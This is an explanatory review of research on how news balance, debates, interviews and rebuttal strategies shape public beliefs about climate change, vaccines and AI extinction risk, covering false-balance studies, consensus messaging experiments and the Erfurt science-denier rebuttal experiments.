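# How interview and debate formats shape what audiences conclude about technical disputes

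## What a format is and how its effect on an audience is measured

Experts often disagree in public about things that most people cannot check for themselves, such as whether a vaccine is safe, what causes global warming, or whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity (AI extinction risk). Such a disagreement is a *technical dispute*. Few lay people read the research behind these disputes. Most hear about them through news reports, stage debates, interviews or lectures, or, as jurors, from witnesses in court. Psychologists, communication researchers, legal scholars and, more recently, AI safety researchers have studied how much the rules of these exchanges affect what people believe, and whether those who change their minds end up closer to the truth.

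A *format* is the set of rules that determine how many people speak, in what order and for how long, who asks the questions, and what the audience learns about the speakers. An expert who talks for twenty minutes has given a lecture, but if an opponent then replies for twenty minutes, the lecture becomes half of a debate. A presenter who spends ten seconds explaining that almost all specialists side with one of the two guests has also changed the format, even if the guests say exactly what they would have said anyway. Such information is easy to overlook because it takes so little time to give.

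### Four common formats

In an *adversarial debate*, two sides argue for opposite answers and try to win over the audience. The best-known kind is the Oxford-style debate, in which the audience votes on a motion before and after hearing the arguments.

In a *moderated interview*, a journalist or host questions a guest. The rules normally allow the journalist only to ask questions, although a question may open with a long statement that disputes what the guest has said (Clayman, *Questions in Broadcast Journalism*, 2007). Interviewers should also challenge untrue or misleading remarks, but this duty conflicts with the duty to stay neutral, since an interviewer who keeps attacking looks partisan (Clayman, *Dilemmas of Neutralism*, 2002). Challenging such remarks is harder on technical subjects because the interviewer must first recognise that a statement is false.

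An *expert monologue* is a talk, article or uninterrupted interview in which one expert makes a case and nobody challenges it. A podcast whose host never objects counts as one, even though two people are talking.

In a *deliberative panel*, members of the public study an issue together before giving their opinion. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the most widely used version. Organisers poll a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants prepare questions for competing experts in small groups with trained moderators, then answer the original poll again at the end.

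Real events often mix formats. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a Harvard book talk on AI extinction risk where the audience heard a 13-minute monologue, followed by a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes and 13 minutes of questions from the floor. If opinions change at such an event, researchers cannot tell which part changed them. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by testing one format at a time. One such format is the *single-adviser session*, in which a lay person questions one expert who argues for one answer.

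### Two kinds of technical dispute

Nearly all experts agree that humans are changing the climate and that vaccines are beneficial, though a few dissent. Experts are split on other claims, including AI extinction risk. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave far higher figures than the rest. Some researchers reject the exercise altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer the questions because he thought many of them took the danger for granted.

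Listeners who cannot judge the arguments can still draw conclusions from the line-up. One speaker per side, with equal time, suggests that expert opinion divides about evenly. When experts do split, that impression is roughly right, and the audience hears objections it would otherwise miss. But the same format is badly misleading when 97 experts in 100 agree, even if every sentence spoken is true. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) states that balance reduces bias only if both positions have equal evidence behind them. Otherwise it becomes *false balance*, which means giving two positions equal space or standing when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one.

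By contrast, a monologue risks hiding real disagreement within a field. A mainstream climate scientist who lectures alone still gives a fair picture of the field, but a lone speaker on AI extinction risk, whether alarmed or dismissive, leaves out a large share of expert opinion.

Experts can disagree without dividing into two equal camps, and a debate between someone who thinks human extinction from AI is nearly certain and someone who thinks the idea is absurd leaves out the researcher who puts the chance at 5%. People also disagree about which kind of dispute they are in. Someone who regards AI extinction risk as a fringe worry will see false balance in a programme that a worried researcher considers fair, or even too cautious.

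### What researchers measure

The simplest measure is *change of opinion*. Researchers or organisers ask the audience the same question before and after the event and compare the answers. Debate organisers usually announce the *net shift*, the change in a position's share of the audience between the two votes, which is easily mistaken for the share of people who changed their minds. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* describes a debate on globalisation in which opponents of the motion rose from 45% to 61% of the live audience, and infers that 16% of the audience changed their minds. Sixteen percent is the minimum. If another 20% had left the "against" camp and a different 20% had joined it, the totals would have been the same, but 56% of the audience would have switched.

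Net shifts are also an awkward way of choosing a winner. The debate series Intelligence Squared gives victory to the side whose share grows by more percentage points. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 of its debates, describes a hypothetical audience that starts out 20% for the motion, 60% against and 20% undecided, and finishes at 30%, 40% and 30%. "For" wins easily. Yet those totals are compatible with 36% of the original supporters switching to "against", only 29% of the opponents switching to "for", and the undecided leaning against, because the larger camp had more people to lose. In six of the 88 real debates, the official loser had won over a larger proportion of both the undecided and its opponents. A debater writing for Econlib, an economics site, notes that a side that starts with no supporters cannot lose. Some voters also cheat by voting against their real view the first time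 and for it the second. In his *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, the organiser of the Soho Forum debates says that he regards margins under 5% as dead heats, partly for this reason.

*Perceived consensus* is the share of experts that a lay person thinks agree with a claim. Researchers might ask, "Out of 100 climate scientists, how many think that humans are warming the planet?" and compare the answers with the actual share. Perceived consensus can change even when a person's own opinion doesn't. Someone may leave a discussion as sure as before that vaccines are safe, but now think that a third of doctors doubt it.

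To measure *accuracy*, an experimenter needs questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the audience does not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about short stories that the people judging the arguments had not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The stories give a cleaner test because people have no prior beliefs about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. The COVID-19 claims are closer to a real technical dispute because people may already have beliefs about them.

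*Calibration* is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is "80% sure" of each of fifty answers gets about forty of them right.

These measures can give very different results for the same debate. Suppose 100 people attend a debate about a claim that is true. Beforehand, 50 believe it and 50 disbelieve it, and all of them are 60% sure of their view. Afterward, 30 believers have become disbelievers, 30 disbelievers have become believers, and everyone is 80% sure. Sixty people have changed their minds, but the net shift is zero and the number who are right is still 50. Calibration has worsened because confidence has risen from 60% to 80% while accuracy has stayed at 50%.

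Researchers can't mark an audience's answers on AI extinction risk in this way, because nobody knows the correct answer. Studies of events on the subject can measure changes in opinion and confidence, and compare the audience's impression of expert consensus with surveys of researchers. But a large change of opinion could be towards the truth or away from it. Evidence on accuracy has to come from other subjects, and applying it to AI risk requires a further argument about how similar the cases are.

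### How to read the comparisons and the statistics

To show that a format caused a change, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A *randomised comparison* makes this possible by assigning people to versions by chance, so that only luck accounts for any other differences between the groups. In the first of three experiments, Schmid and colleagues randomly assigned 101 psychology students to one of four versions of a mock television discussion about vaccination, and asked about their attitudes before and after.

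A *before-and-after survey without a control group* questions only the people who attended. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares matched the answers 89 people gave just before and just after the event, but had no second group that heard an unrelated talk, such as one on astronomy. *One-Group Designs*, a chapter of a university textbook on research methods, lists rival explanations for any change in such a survey. Something else may have changed people's answers in the meantime, though this is unlikely within about an hour. Answering the questions the first time may have set people thinking. People with extreme first scores also tend to score less extremely the second time, which is called regression to the mean.

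*Self-selection* is a separate problem that limits whom the result applies to. People who choose to spend an evening on human extinction differ from people who stay at home, and attendees who fill in forms differ from the rest. At Harvard, 89 of some 180 attendees, about half, filled them in. Randomisation does not solve this problem. In the vaccination experiment, it made the four groups comparable with one another, but it did not make the participants, psychology students who took part for course credit, typical of television viewers.

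Studies use different scales, so researchers convert differences into a *standardised effect size*. *Hedges' g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for sample size:

$$g = \frac{\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2}{\text{pooled standard deviation}} \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)$$

If two groups of 20 people average 70 and 60 on a 100-point attitude scale, with a standard deviation of 20, their means differ by 0.5 standard deviations, or 0.49 after the correction. A person picked at random from the higher group will outscore one picked from the lower group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were alike. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8),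 but warns against applying them rigidly, since an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a great deal. When researchers compare the same people before and after, a negative value normally means the score fell.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range around such an estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. This does not mean that a single interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, a reading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* identifies as a fallacy. For the two groups of 20, the interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 1.12, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, it would run from about 0.30 to 0.70.

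The *Brier score* combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave to each claim being true and the correct answer, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and answering "50%" to everything earns 0.25. The audience in the invented debate goes from 0.26 to 0.34, so by the end it would have scored better by answering "50%" to everything. Rahman and colleagues use the score to measure calibration, and so does *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an experiment with debates between large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But the score also depends on how much people know. Someone who answers "50%" to an equal mix of true and false claims is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which claims are true. A better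 Brier score can therefore come from knowing more as well as from judging one's own confidence better.

### The nine cases

| Format | Subject | Audience | What researchers or officials assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report with equal space for two sides | Climate change, vaccines | Participants in experiments | Perceived consensus and opinions |
| Radio discussion with a science denier | Mainly vaccination | Students and online participants | Attitudes and intentions, before and after |
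| BBC interview with Nigel Lawson, 2017 | Climate change | Radio listeners | Compliance with broadcasting standards |
| Opposing expert witnesses | Scientific evidence in court | Jurors, mostly in mock trials | Verdicts and views of the evidence |
| Two debaters, or a single-adviser session | Short stories, COVID-19 claims | Lay judges in experiments | Accuracy and calibration |
| News coverage, 2026 | AI extinction risk | News audiences | What fair balance requires |
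| Stage debate, 2023 | AI extinction risk | Debate audience | Net shift |
| Talk and moderated conversation, Harvard, 2026 | AI extinction risk | Self-selected attendees | Opinion and confidence, before and after |
| Deliberative polls | Climate and AI policy | Random samples of the public | Change of opinion |

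## News reports that give two sides equal space: climate and vaccine experiments

Much of the research on false balance goes back to *Balance as bias* (2004). Boykoff and Boykoff took a random sample of 636 stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers printed between 1988 and 2002, and sorted the 340 that dealt with its causes. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35% mentioned both but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The rest split evenly between stories that stressed the doubts and stories that gave only the human explanation.

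In 1988 and 1989, most stories stressed the human contribution to global warming. Balance became the norm from 1990, when politicians and a small group of sceptical scientists began to give reporters an opposing side to quote, even though scientists were becoming more confident about the human role. Boykoff and Boykoff cite an earlier explanation that journalists typically lack both the time and the expertise to check scientific claims, so they quote both sides instead.

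They also examined how newspapers covered what to do about warming. They found that 78% of stories gave similar attention to cautious and urgent measures, and they counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts the finding about the science but objects that the paper confuses it with the separate question of what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because how fast to cut emissions depends partly on costs and values, and a report can fairly give several views of those. An earlier post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), points to surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. If so, the balanced stories had done less damage than the paper implied, but a count of articles cannot settle that because it doesn't measure what readers believed.

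### Later counts

The 53% figure no longer describes climate reporting well. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), which Maxwell Boykoff co-wrote, examined coverage from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% conveyed the scientific consensus. Fewer than 6% balanced it against natural causes, and about 4% denied or played down the human role. In each of the three American papers, more than 91% of these articles conveyed the consensus.

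The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the later one included letters and editorials, but that is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 53% to under 6%. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that balanced coverage dominates, and note that other researchers still often cite the 2004 paper as evidence of a current problem. Some newspapers remained well below the average. Only 71% of relevant articles in Canada's *National Post* conveyed the consensus, compared with 97% in the *Toronto Star*. Accuracy also dipped to 82% in 2010, after hackers published climate scientists' emails.

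The most quoted count for vaccines comes from Christopher Clarke of Cornell University, who classed 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles on vaccines and autism between 1998 and 2006 as balanced, according to The Dish's *How Vaccine Denial Spread* (2013). He counted an article as balanced if it mentioned both positions or neither, so the figures overstate how often readers saw two opposing sides. According to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, journalists covering a September 2025 announcement also presented the American president's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. The review offers this as a judgement and gives no new count.

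### What balanced articles do to readers

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four articles. One gave claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one gave only claims against it, one gave only claims for it, and one was about something else. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) reports a companion experiment with 320 undergraduates, in which readers of the balanced article were also less willing to have their future children vaccinated.

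In the first experiment, the belief that experts were divided statistically accounted for the link between reading the balanced article and feeling less certain. This fits the idea that readers infer what experts in the field think from the speakers in an article, but does not prove it. The researchers randomly assigned readers to articles but could not assign their beliefs about experts, so some readers may have begun to doubt the vaccine first and then assumed that doctors doubted it too.

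The balanced article also contained arguments that the "against" article did not, so readers may have responded to those arguments rather than to the equal space. Readers who know nothing else about the field can reasonably infer from two opposed quotations that experts disagree. To show that balance itself distorts readers' conclusions, an experimenter has to tell them how expert opinion is divided and test whether the quotations still mislead them.

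### A worked example: economists on a carbon tax

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used real opinions from a panel of economists at leading American universities. Ninety-three percent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than measures such as fuel-economy rules for cars, while 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Thirty-eight percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, while 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed.

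Koehler recruited 402 Americans online and showed each one a statement drawn at random from these two and two others. One group saw just the statement and the percentages. The other group also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, each next to a silhouette of a person. On the carbon tax, the economist who agreed called the question "as clear as economics gets", while the one who disagreed said that both policies were ineffective and that a large enough tax was not feasible worldwide. Koehler told participants that one comment came from each side, so they knew that the second economist was among the 2% who disagreed.

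He then asked three questions about the panel. How much did the economists agree, on a seven-point scale? If you picked two of them at random, how likely would they be to share an opinion? If you asked 20 more, how many would agree with the statement? The percentages are enough to answer the last two. Two random panel members share an opinion if both agree, both are uncertain or both disagree, so for the carbon tax the probability is

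$$0.93^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.87$$

and for the minimum wage it is about 0.35. Of 20 further economists, one would expect about 19 to back the carbon tax statement and about 8 the one on the minimum wage. The comments should not change any of these answers. Anyone who has seen the percentages already knows that a dissenter exists.

Koehler combined the three measures and compared the two statements on which economists largely agreed (the carbon tax and higher taxi fares at busy times) with the two on which they split (the minimum wage and the effect of robots on pay). People who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between the two pairs. Nearly all of the difference came from the high-agreement statements, where giving both sides equal space made the panel seem more divided than it was. The comments had little effect on how people judged the other two statements.

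The same people were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. But the effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors did not explain. Analyzed on its own, the question about 20 more economists did not give a statistically significant result.

### The film experiments

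Koehler ran three further experiments using film reviews, with about 740 people in the final analysis. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Koehler removed the titles so that nobody could rely on their own taste. Five films had strong reviews and five had mixed ones. Some participants also read an extract from the most positive and the most negative review of each film.

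Those extracts made people worse at telling good films from mediocre ones in all three experiments, with standardised effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The change in raw scores could be tiny. In the first experiment, the average gap between good and mediocre films was 35.4 points out of 100 without the extracts and 34.3 with them. Participants had little room for error because they could see the full count, which ordinary readers rarely can.

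The effect was largest in the third experiment, in which participants had to rate each extract before judging the film. Most news reports also draw attention to the quotations, which take up most of the space, while the state of expert opinion gets a sentence at best. In this experiment Koehler also asked whether critics generally agreed with one another. People who had seen ten pairs of opposed extracts rated agreement more than a standard deviation lower than people who had seen only the counts. Some of them may have been rating agreement among the extracts, which Koehler had chosen for being extreme. Even so, the result suggests that repeated two-sided reports could make experts in general seem to disagree more than they do, even if each report does little harm.

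Other researchers have had less consistent results. Koehler describes a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which adding a comment from a dissenting expert did not reliably change how certain the science seemed, but mentioning studies with opposite results did. In a 2012 experiment by Jensen and Hurley, conflicting articles made readers less certain about one issue and more certain about another.

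### Why a quotation can outweigh a count

The simplest explanation is that a person making an argument is more vivid than a percentage. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that individual cases often influence people more than summary statistics do. People also find it hard to allow for how someone selected the evidence. In an experiment that Koehler cites, participants saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard and drew conclusions about prison guards in general, even though the researchers had told them this one was atypical. A reader can likewise know that a journalist went looking for a dissenter and still give the dissenter too much weight.

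Two opposed speakers may also lead readers to picture the field as two camps, which moves their estimates of expert opinion closer to an even split. Or the conflict itself may unsettle readers. People who hear both sides of a legal case are less confident in their predictions than people who hear one side, even when the extra information has made those predictions more accurate. Lower confidence is therefore not always harmful, but it is when the conflict comes from the journalist's choice of guests and gives the reader almost no information about the evidence.

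Koehler also considered whether any uninformative quotation dilutes the useful information in the count. He thought this less likely, because two typical, similar reviews did not blur people's judgements as the opposed ones did. That evidence is weak, since the group who read typical reviews scored between the other two and did not differ significantly from either. His experiments cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. He suggested three tests: varying conditions that affect how far people correct a first impression, quoting experts in proportion to their numbers, and reminding readers that the journalist had picked people who disagree. Schmid and colleagues later tried similar ideas in their mock discussions about vaccination, where they outnumbered the dissenter and forewarned the audience.

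David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern University, draws on memory research in the university's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*. He says people tend to believe claims that come to mind easily, so a false claim they have seen once in the news may seem believable when they see it again.

### Does stating the weight of evidence repair the damage?

Many journalists would rather keep the dissenter and add a *weight-of-evidence statement*, which explicitly describes how expert opinion or the evidence is divided. The ethics handbook of NPR, the American public radio network, recommends this practice, as did the BBC's governing body in 2014.

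Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, found that weight-of-evidence statements can reduce the uncertainty readers feel after seeing a strong claim set against a weak one. Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When Fairness is Flawed*, ran three experiments on climate change in which participants read a contrarian view either alone or paired with the consensus view. Both groups came away thinking that fewer experts agreed, whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Some participants then read a statement of the expert consensus, which reduced the contrarian's influence, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021).

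This seems to contradict Koehler's finding that quotations misled participants even when they had exact figures. Three differences between the experiments might explain the different results.

Imundo and Rapp put the statement last, when it may be freshest in people's minds. But Koehler showed some people the percentages before the economists' comments and others after them, and the order made no difference to perceived agreement. This was a weak test of order, because everything appeared on one screen and people could look back, which they can't do during a broadcast.

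Telling people the consensus figure before they read a balanced article can also help. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment in which people who read a balanced climate article put the scientific consensus on human-caused climate change at 63.5% on average. Those who had first read that 97% of climate scientists agree put it at 86.1%. Later misinformation can still lower people's estimates, though. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which 207 people read a consensus message. Some then saw a bogus petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change, and their estimates of the consensus fell.

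The wording of a message about scientific agreement greatly affects how much agreement people perceive. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (2015), Myers, Maibach and colleagues showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advertisement on it. People who saw an advertisement for a mobile phone thought on average that 63% of climate scientists accepted human-caused climate change. The average was almost the same, 62%, among those who read that "an overwhelming majority" did so, but it was 78% among those who read "97.5%".

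The more precise messages in this experiment also tended to contain larger numbers, so precision alone may not explain the gain. Either way, a journalist's use of a phrase like "most scientists agree" may have no effect. In a second experiment, Myers and colleagues found that people gave higher estimates if they had guessed the figure before learning it. Koehler mentions a 2015 experiment on vaccines in which a numerical statement did more to offset false balance when a photograph of scientists accompanied it.

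But wording cannot explain why distortion remained in Koehler's experiments, because his percentages were as exact as they could be.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers compared different things. Koehler gave everyone the count and tested whether quotations still did harm. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement helped people who had already met a contrarian. The answer to both questions can be yes. Suppose a statement raises an audience's estimate of the consensus by 20 points and a dissenter lowers it by 5. The statement is well worth including, but the audience would have been even better informed without the dissenter.

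The topics also differ. Americans start out badly underestimating the consensus on climate change, so a true figure can raise their estimates a lot. Koehler's participants had no such misconception about an unnamed film, and he measured how well they told agreement from disagreement, which is harder to improve than a single estimate. One experiment could measure both effects by showing separate groups the statement alone, the dissenter alone, both or neither. Cook and colleagues came close, but none of their groups read the 97% figure without the balanced article, so their results cannot show how much higher than 86.1% the estimate would have been without that article.

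### From perceived consensus to belief and policy

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed the *gateway belief model*, in which perceived consensus influences people's own beliefs. People who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree become somewhat more convinced and more worried, and then more willing to support public action. Researchers call attempts to use this effect *consensus messaging*.

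Survey results fit the model. Van der Linden (2021) cites an analysis of 30 studies in which perceived consensus was the third-largest psychological predictor of belief in climate change. But surveys cannot show whether perceiving a consensus leads people to believe in climate change or the reverse. Someone who already rejects climate change for political reasons has a motive to think that scientists are divided.

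Experiments deal with that problem and usually show an effect that shrinks at each step. For example, Cook and colleagues randomly assigned 714 Americans to five groups, three of which appear below.

| Average answer | No article | Balanced article | 97% figure, then balanced article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (%) | 68.9 | 63.5 | 86.1 |
| Acceptance of human-caused warming (rating) | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.52 |
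| Human share of climate trends (%) | 50.7 | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Support for climate policy (rating) | 3.55 | 3.50 | 3.70 |

The balanced article lowered perceived consensus by about 0.24 standard deviations, which only just reached statistical significance. Acceptance of warming fell by about 0.17 and support for policy by about 0.06, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. People who saw the 97% figure before the balanced article scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on perceived consensus than people who read only the article, but only 0.3 higher on acceptance and 0.23 higher on policy support. With about 140 people in each group, each of these estimates has a margin of error of around plus or minus 0.23.

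Part of that steep drop comes from how researchers ask the question. Someone who has just read "97%" and is then asked what percentage of scientists agree can answer from memory without changing their views. A consensus message is therefore most certain to look successful when researchers measure perceived consensus, which makes this the least useful measure of whether the message persuades.

Syntheses of many experiments indicate that highlighting the scientific consensus has a real but limited effect. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools research on every step in the model and concludes that highlighting the consensus increases support for public action on climate change. The model predicts smaller changes in people's own beliefs and feelings than in perceived consensus.

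Establishing how the message works remains harder than establishing its effect. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a multi-country study of a related message about what the public believes, notes that some experiments found that scientific-consensus messages changed other attitudes directly, while others found indirect changes through perceived consensus. Evidence for an indirect effect has the same weakness as Dixon and Clarke's analysis, because experimenters randomise the message but only measure the belief that supposedly carries its influence.

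In the largest US experiment on climate messages, a team led by Jan Voelkel tested ten of the most-cited kinds on 13,000 Americans. Messages about the scientific consensus had the strongest effect on the belief that the world has warmed, but even the best message moved beliefs by only a few percentage points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that the most successful message combined the consensus with a warning about the fake debates used to undermine it. None of the messages increased donations to environmental organisations, and a summary on Fabio Giglietto's site reports that the consensus message reduced them.

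Critics have worried more about another kind of backfire, in which conservatives who feel pressured by messages about the scientific consensus on climate change might resist them and end up less convinced than before. An earlier experiment had found this among strong supporters of free markets. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants in total. They found little sign that the messages made conservatives less convinced, though conservatives may well resent them. This should reassure a broadcaster who fears that stating the consensus will alienate half of the audience, although stating it may not persuade that half.

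In almost all of these experiments, paid participants read material on a screen, and the whole test took minutes. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants instead read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, during short conversations about climate change. Beliefs shifted there too, but the sample was small.

There is less evidence on vaccines. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, people who read about the medical consensus estimated agreement among doctors at about 90%, compared with 84% in the control group. They were also less inclined to believe that vaccines are linked to autism and more supportive of vaccination. However, the control group had only 43 people, so its averages are imprecise. For example, the difference in perceived vaccine risk was only about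 1.5 times its standard error, while researchers normally look for about two.

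## Answering a science denier in a radio discussion: the Erfurt experiments

A newspaper reporter can leave a dissenter out of a story or add a sentence about how expert opinion is divided. A scientist invited to face the same dissenter on air can only accept or decline.

Peter Hotez, who develops vaccines at Baylor College of Medicine, had to make that choice in June 2023. After Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then running for president, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast, Hotez shared an article accusing the show of spreading vaccine misinformation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Vaccine scientist says he was stalked following Joe Rogan debate challenge*, Rogan responded by offering $100,000 to charity if Hotez would debate Kennedy.

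Other wealthy people added to the offer. TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Offers $100,000 to Leading Vaccine Researcher to Debate RFK Jr* reports that Elon Musk said Hotez was "afraid of a public debate". Hotez refused, and WBUR's *Nobel Prize-nominated infectious disease doc targeted by anti-vaccine groups after refusing debate* (2023) describes the harassment and threats that followed.

In the American Medical Association interview *Dr. Peter Hotez on the anti-science movement*, Hotez gave two reasons for refusing to debate Kennedy. The first was that scientists normally test claims by submitting papers to journals and facing critical audiences at conferences, and rarely by debating. The second was that he knew Kennedy's habits from a series of phone calls requested by the US National Institutes of Health. Kennedy had blamed autism on the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, then on a preservative called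 thimerosal, then on giving vaccines too close together, moving on each time research ruled out the previous explanation. Hotez expected always to be "one behind" in a public debate. The money on offer had reached about $2 million, but he thought such a debate would set the field back.

The Daily Beast's *Here's Why Legitimate Scientists Should Debate RFK Jr* argues the opposite. It concedes that public debates do not settle scientific questions, but argues that they can reach undecided listeners who will never open a journal or watch Hotez on cable news. Refusing also lets Kennedy's supporters portray scientists as frightened, which, according to the article, is worse than anything he could say on air. The broadcaster Mehdi Hasan had objected that debates between experts and cranks can only "elevate the cranks". The article argues that anti-vaccine views were already too popular to disappear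 if scientists ignored them.

The investor Bill Ackman went further and suggested that only a public debate would reveal the truth about vaccines, according to Fortune (2023). A debate can't do that, because the audience's reaction shows only who was more persuasive. But much of the disagreement between Hotez and his critics is about things an experiment can measure, such as how much a speaker like Kennedy changes listeners' minds and how much of that change a scientist can undo by answering. Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, two psychologists at the University of Erfurt in Germany, had published a test of this four years earlier.

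### Six experiments, five of them on an invented disease

In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), Schmid and Betsch distinguish *science deniers* from sceptics. A sceptic changes their mind when the evidence changes, while a denier accepts only evidence that fits what they already believe. The label makes sense only when the evidence clearly favours one side, so their results apply to disputes like the one over vaccine safety, not to questions that divide experts.

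The researchers ran six online experiments, with 1,773 people in the final analysis. Five were about a vaccine against "dysomeria", a made-up disease, so participants could have opinions about vaccines in general but not about this one. Using a made-up disease also avoided putting anyone off a vaccine they might need. The other experiment was about action against climate change.

Participants first rated their attitude to vaccination against the disease and how likely they would be to get vaccinated. They then heard or read a radio discussion in which a denier made two arguments, and answered the same questions again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the discussion. In one, nobody replied to the denier. In the other three, an advocate for science answered each argument with a *topic rebuttal* (giving the facts about the subject), a *technique rebuttal*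 (naming the misleading form of argument) or both.

In one argument, the denier, Mr Miller, says that nobody can predict the vaccine's side effects and doctors cannot rule out complications, so people can't be expected to accept the injection until it is 100% safe. The advocate, Mr Smith, can answer with facts about the vaccine, for example that official laboratories independently check every batch. Or he can point out that Miller's standard is impossible, because no medical product is 100% safe, and that it would also rule out aspirin and heart surgery. Miller's second argument is a conspiracy theory about the health authorities.

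The scripts drew on guidance from the World Health Organization's European office, which sorts arguments against vaccines by topic and by technique. The topics are the threat of the disease, alternatives to vaccination, effectiveness, safety and trust. The techniques are conspiracy theories, fake experts, selective evidence, impossible expectations, and misrepresentation or false logic. An advocate who uses only one kind of rebuttal therefore needs to prepare five basic replies instead of 25, one for each combination of topic and technique. In Scientific American's *How to Debate a Science Denier*, Betsch explains that she considers technique rebuttal more efficient because the same techniques turn up on many subjects, while topic rebuttal requires detailed knowledge of the research.

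### How much a reply helps

Across all versions, the discussion lowered attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.46) and intentions by 0.21 (0.08 to 0.35). People who heard any kind of rebuttal to Miller ended up about 0.49 standard deviations higher on attitudes and 0.57 higher on intentions than people who heard no reply.

This table gives the effect of each kind of rebuttal on intentions, as Hedges' *g*. Positive numbers mean the rebuttal reduced the damage.

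| Experiment | Participants | Topic rebuttal | Technique rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vaccination, heard | 112 German students | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2. Vaccination, read | 164 German adults | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 3. Vaccination, read | 201 German adults | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 4. Vaccination, read | 227 US residents | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 5. Climate, read | 148 people in Germany | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 6. Vaccination, read | 921 US residents | 0.36 | 0.37 |
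| All six | 1,773 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Technique rebuttal had an effect of 0.31 on attitudes, and topic rebuttal 0.21. Schmid and Betsch expected combining the two to work best because the combination contained better arguments and was longer. Yet it added only 0.14 on attitudes and 0.09 on intentions compared with a single kind of rebuttal, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with a modest benefit, but the largest experiment found none. An advocate who can do only one kind well probably loses little by leaving out the other.

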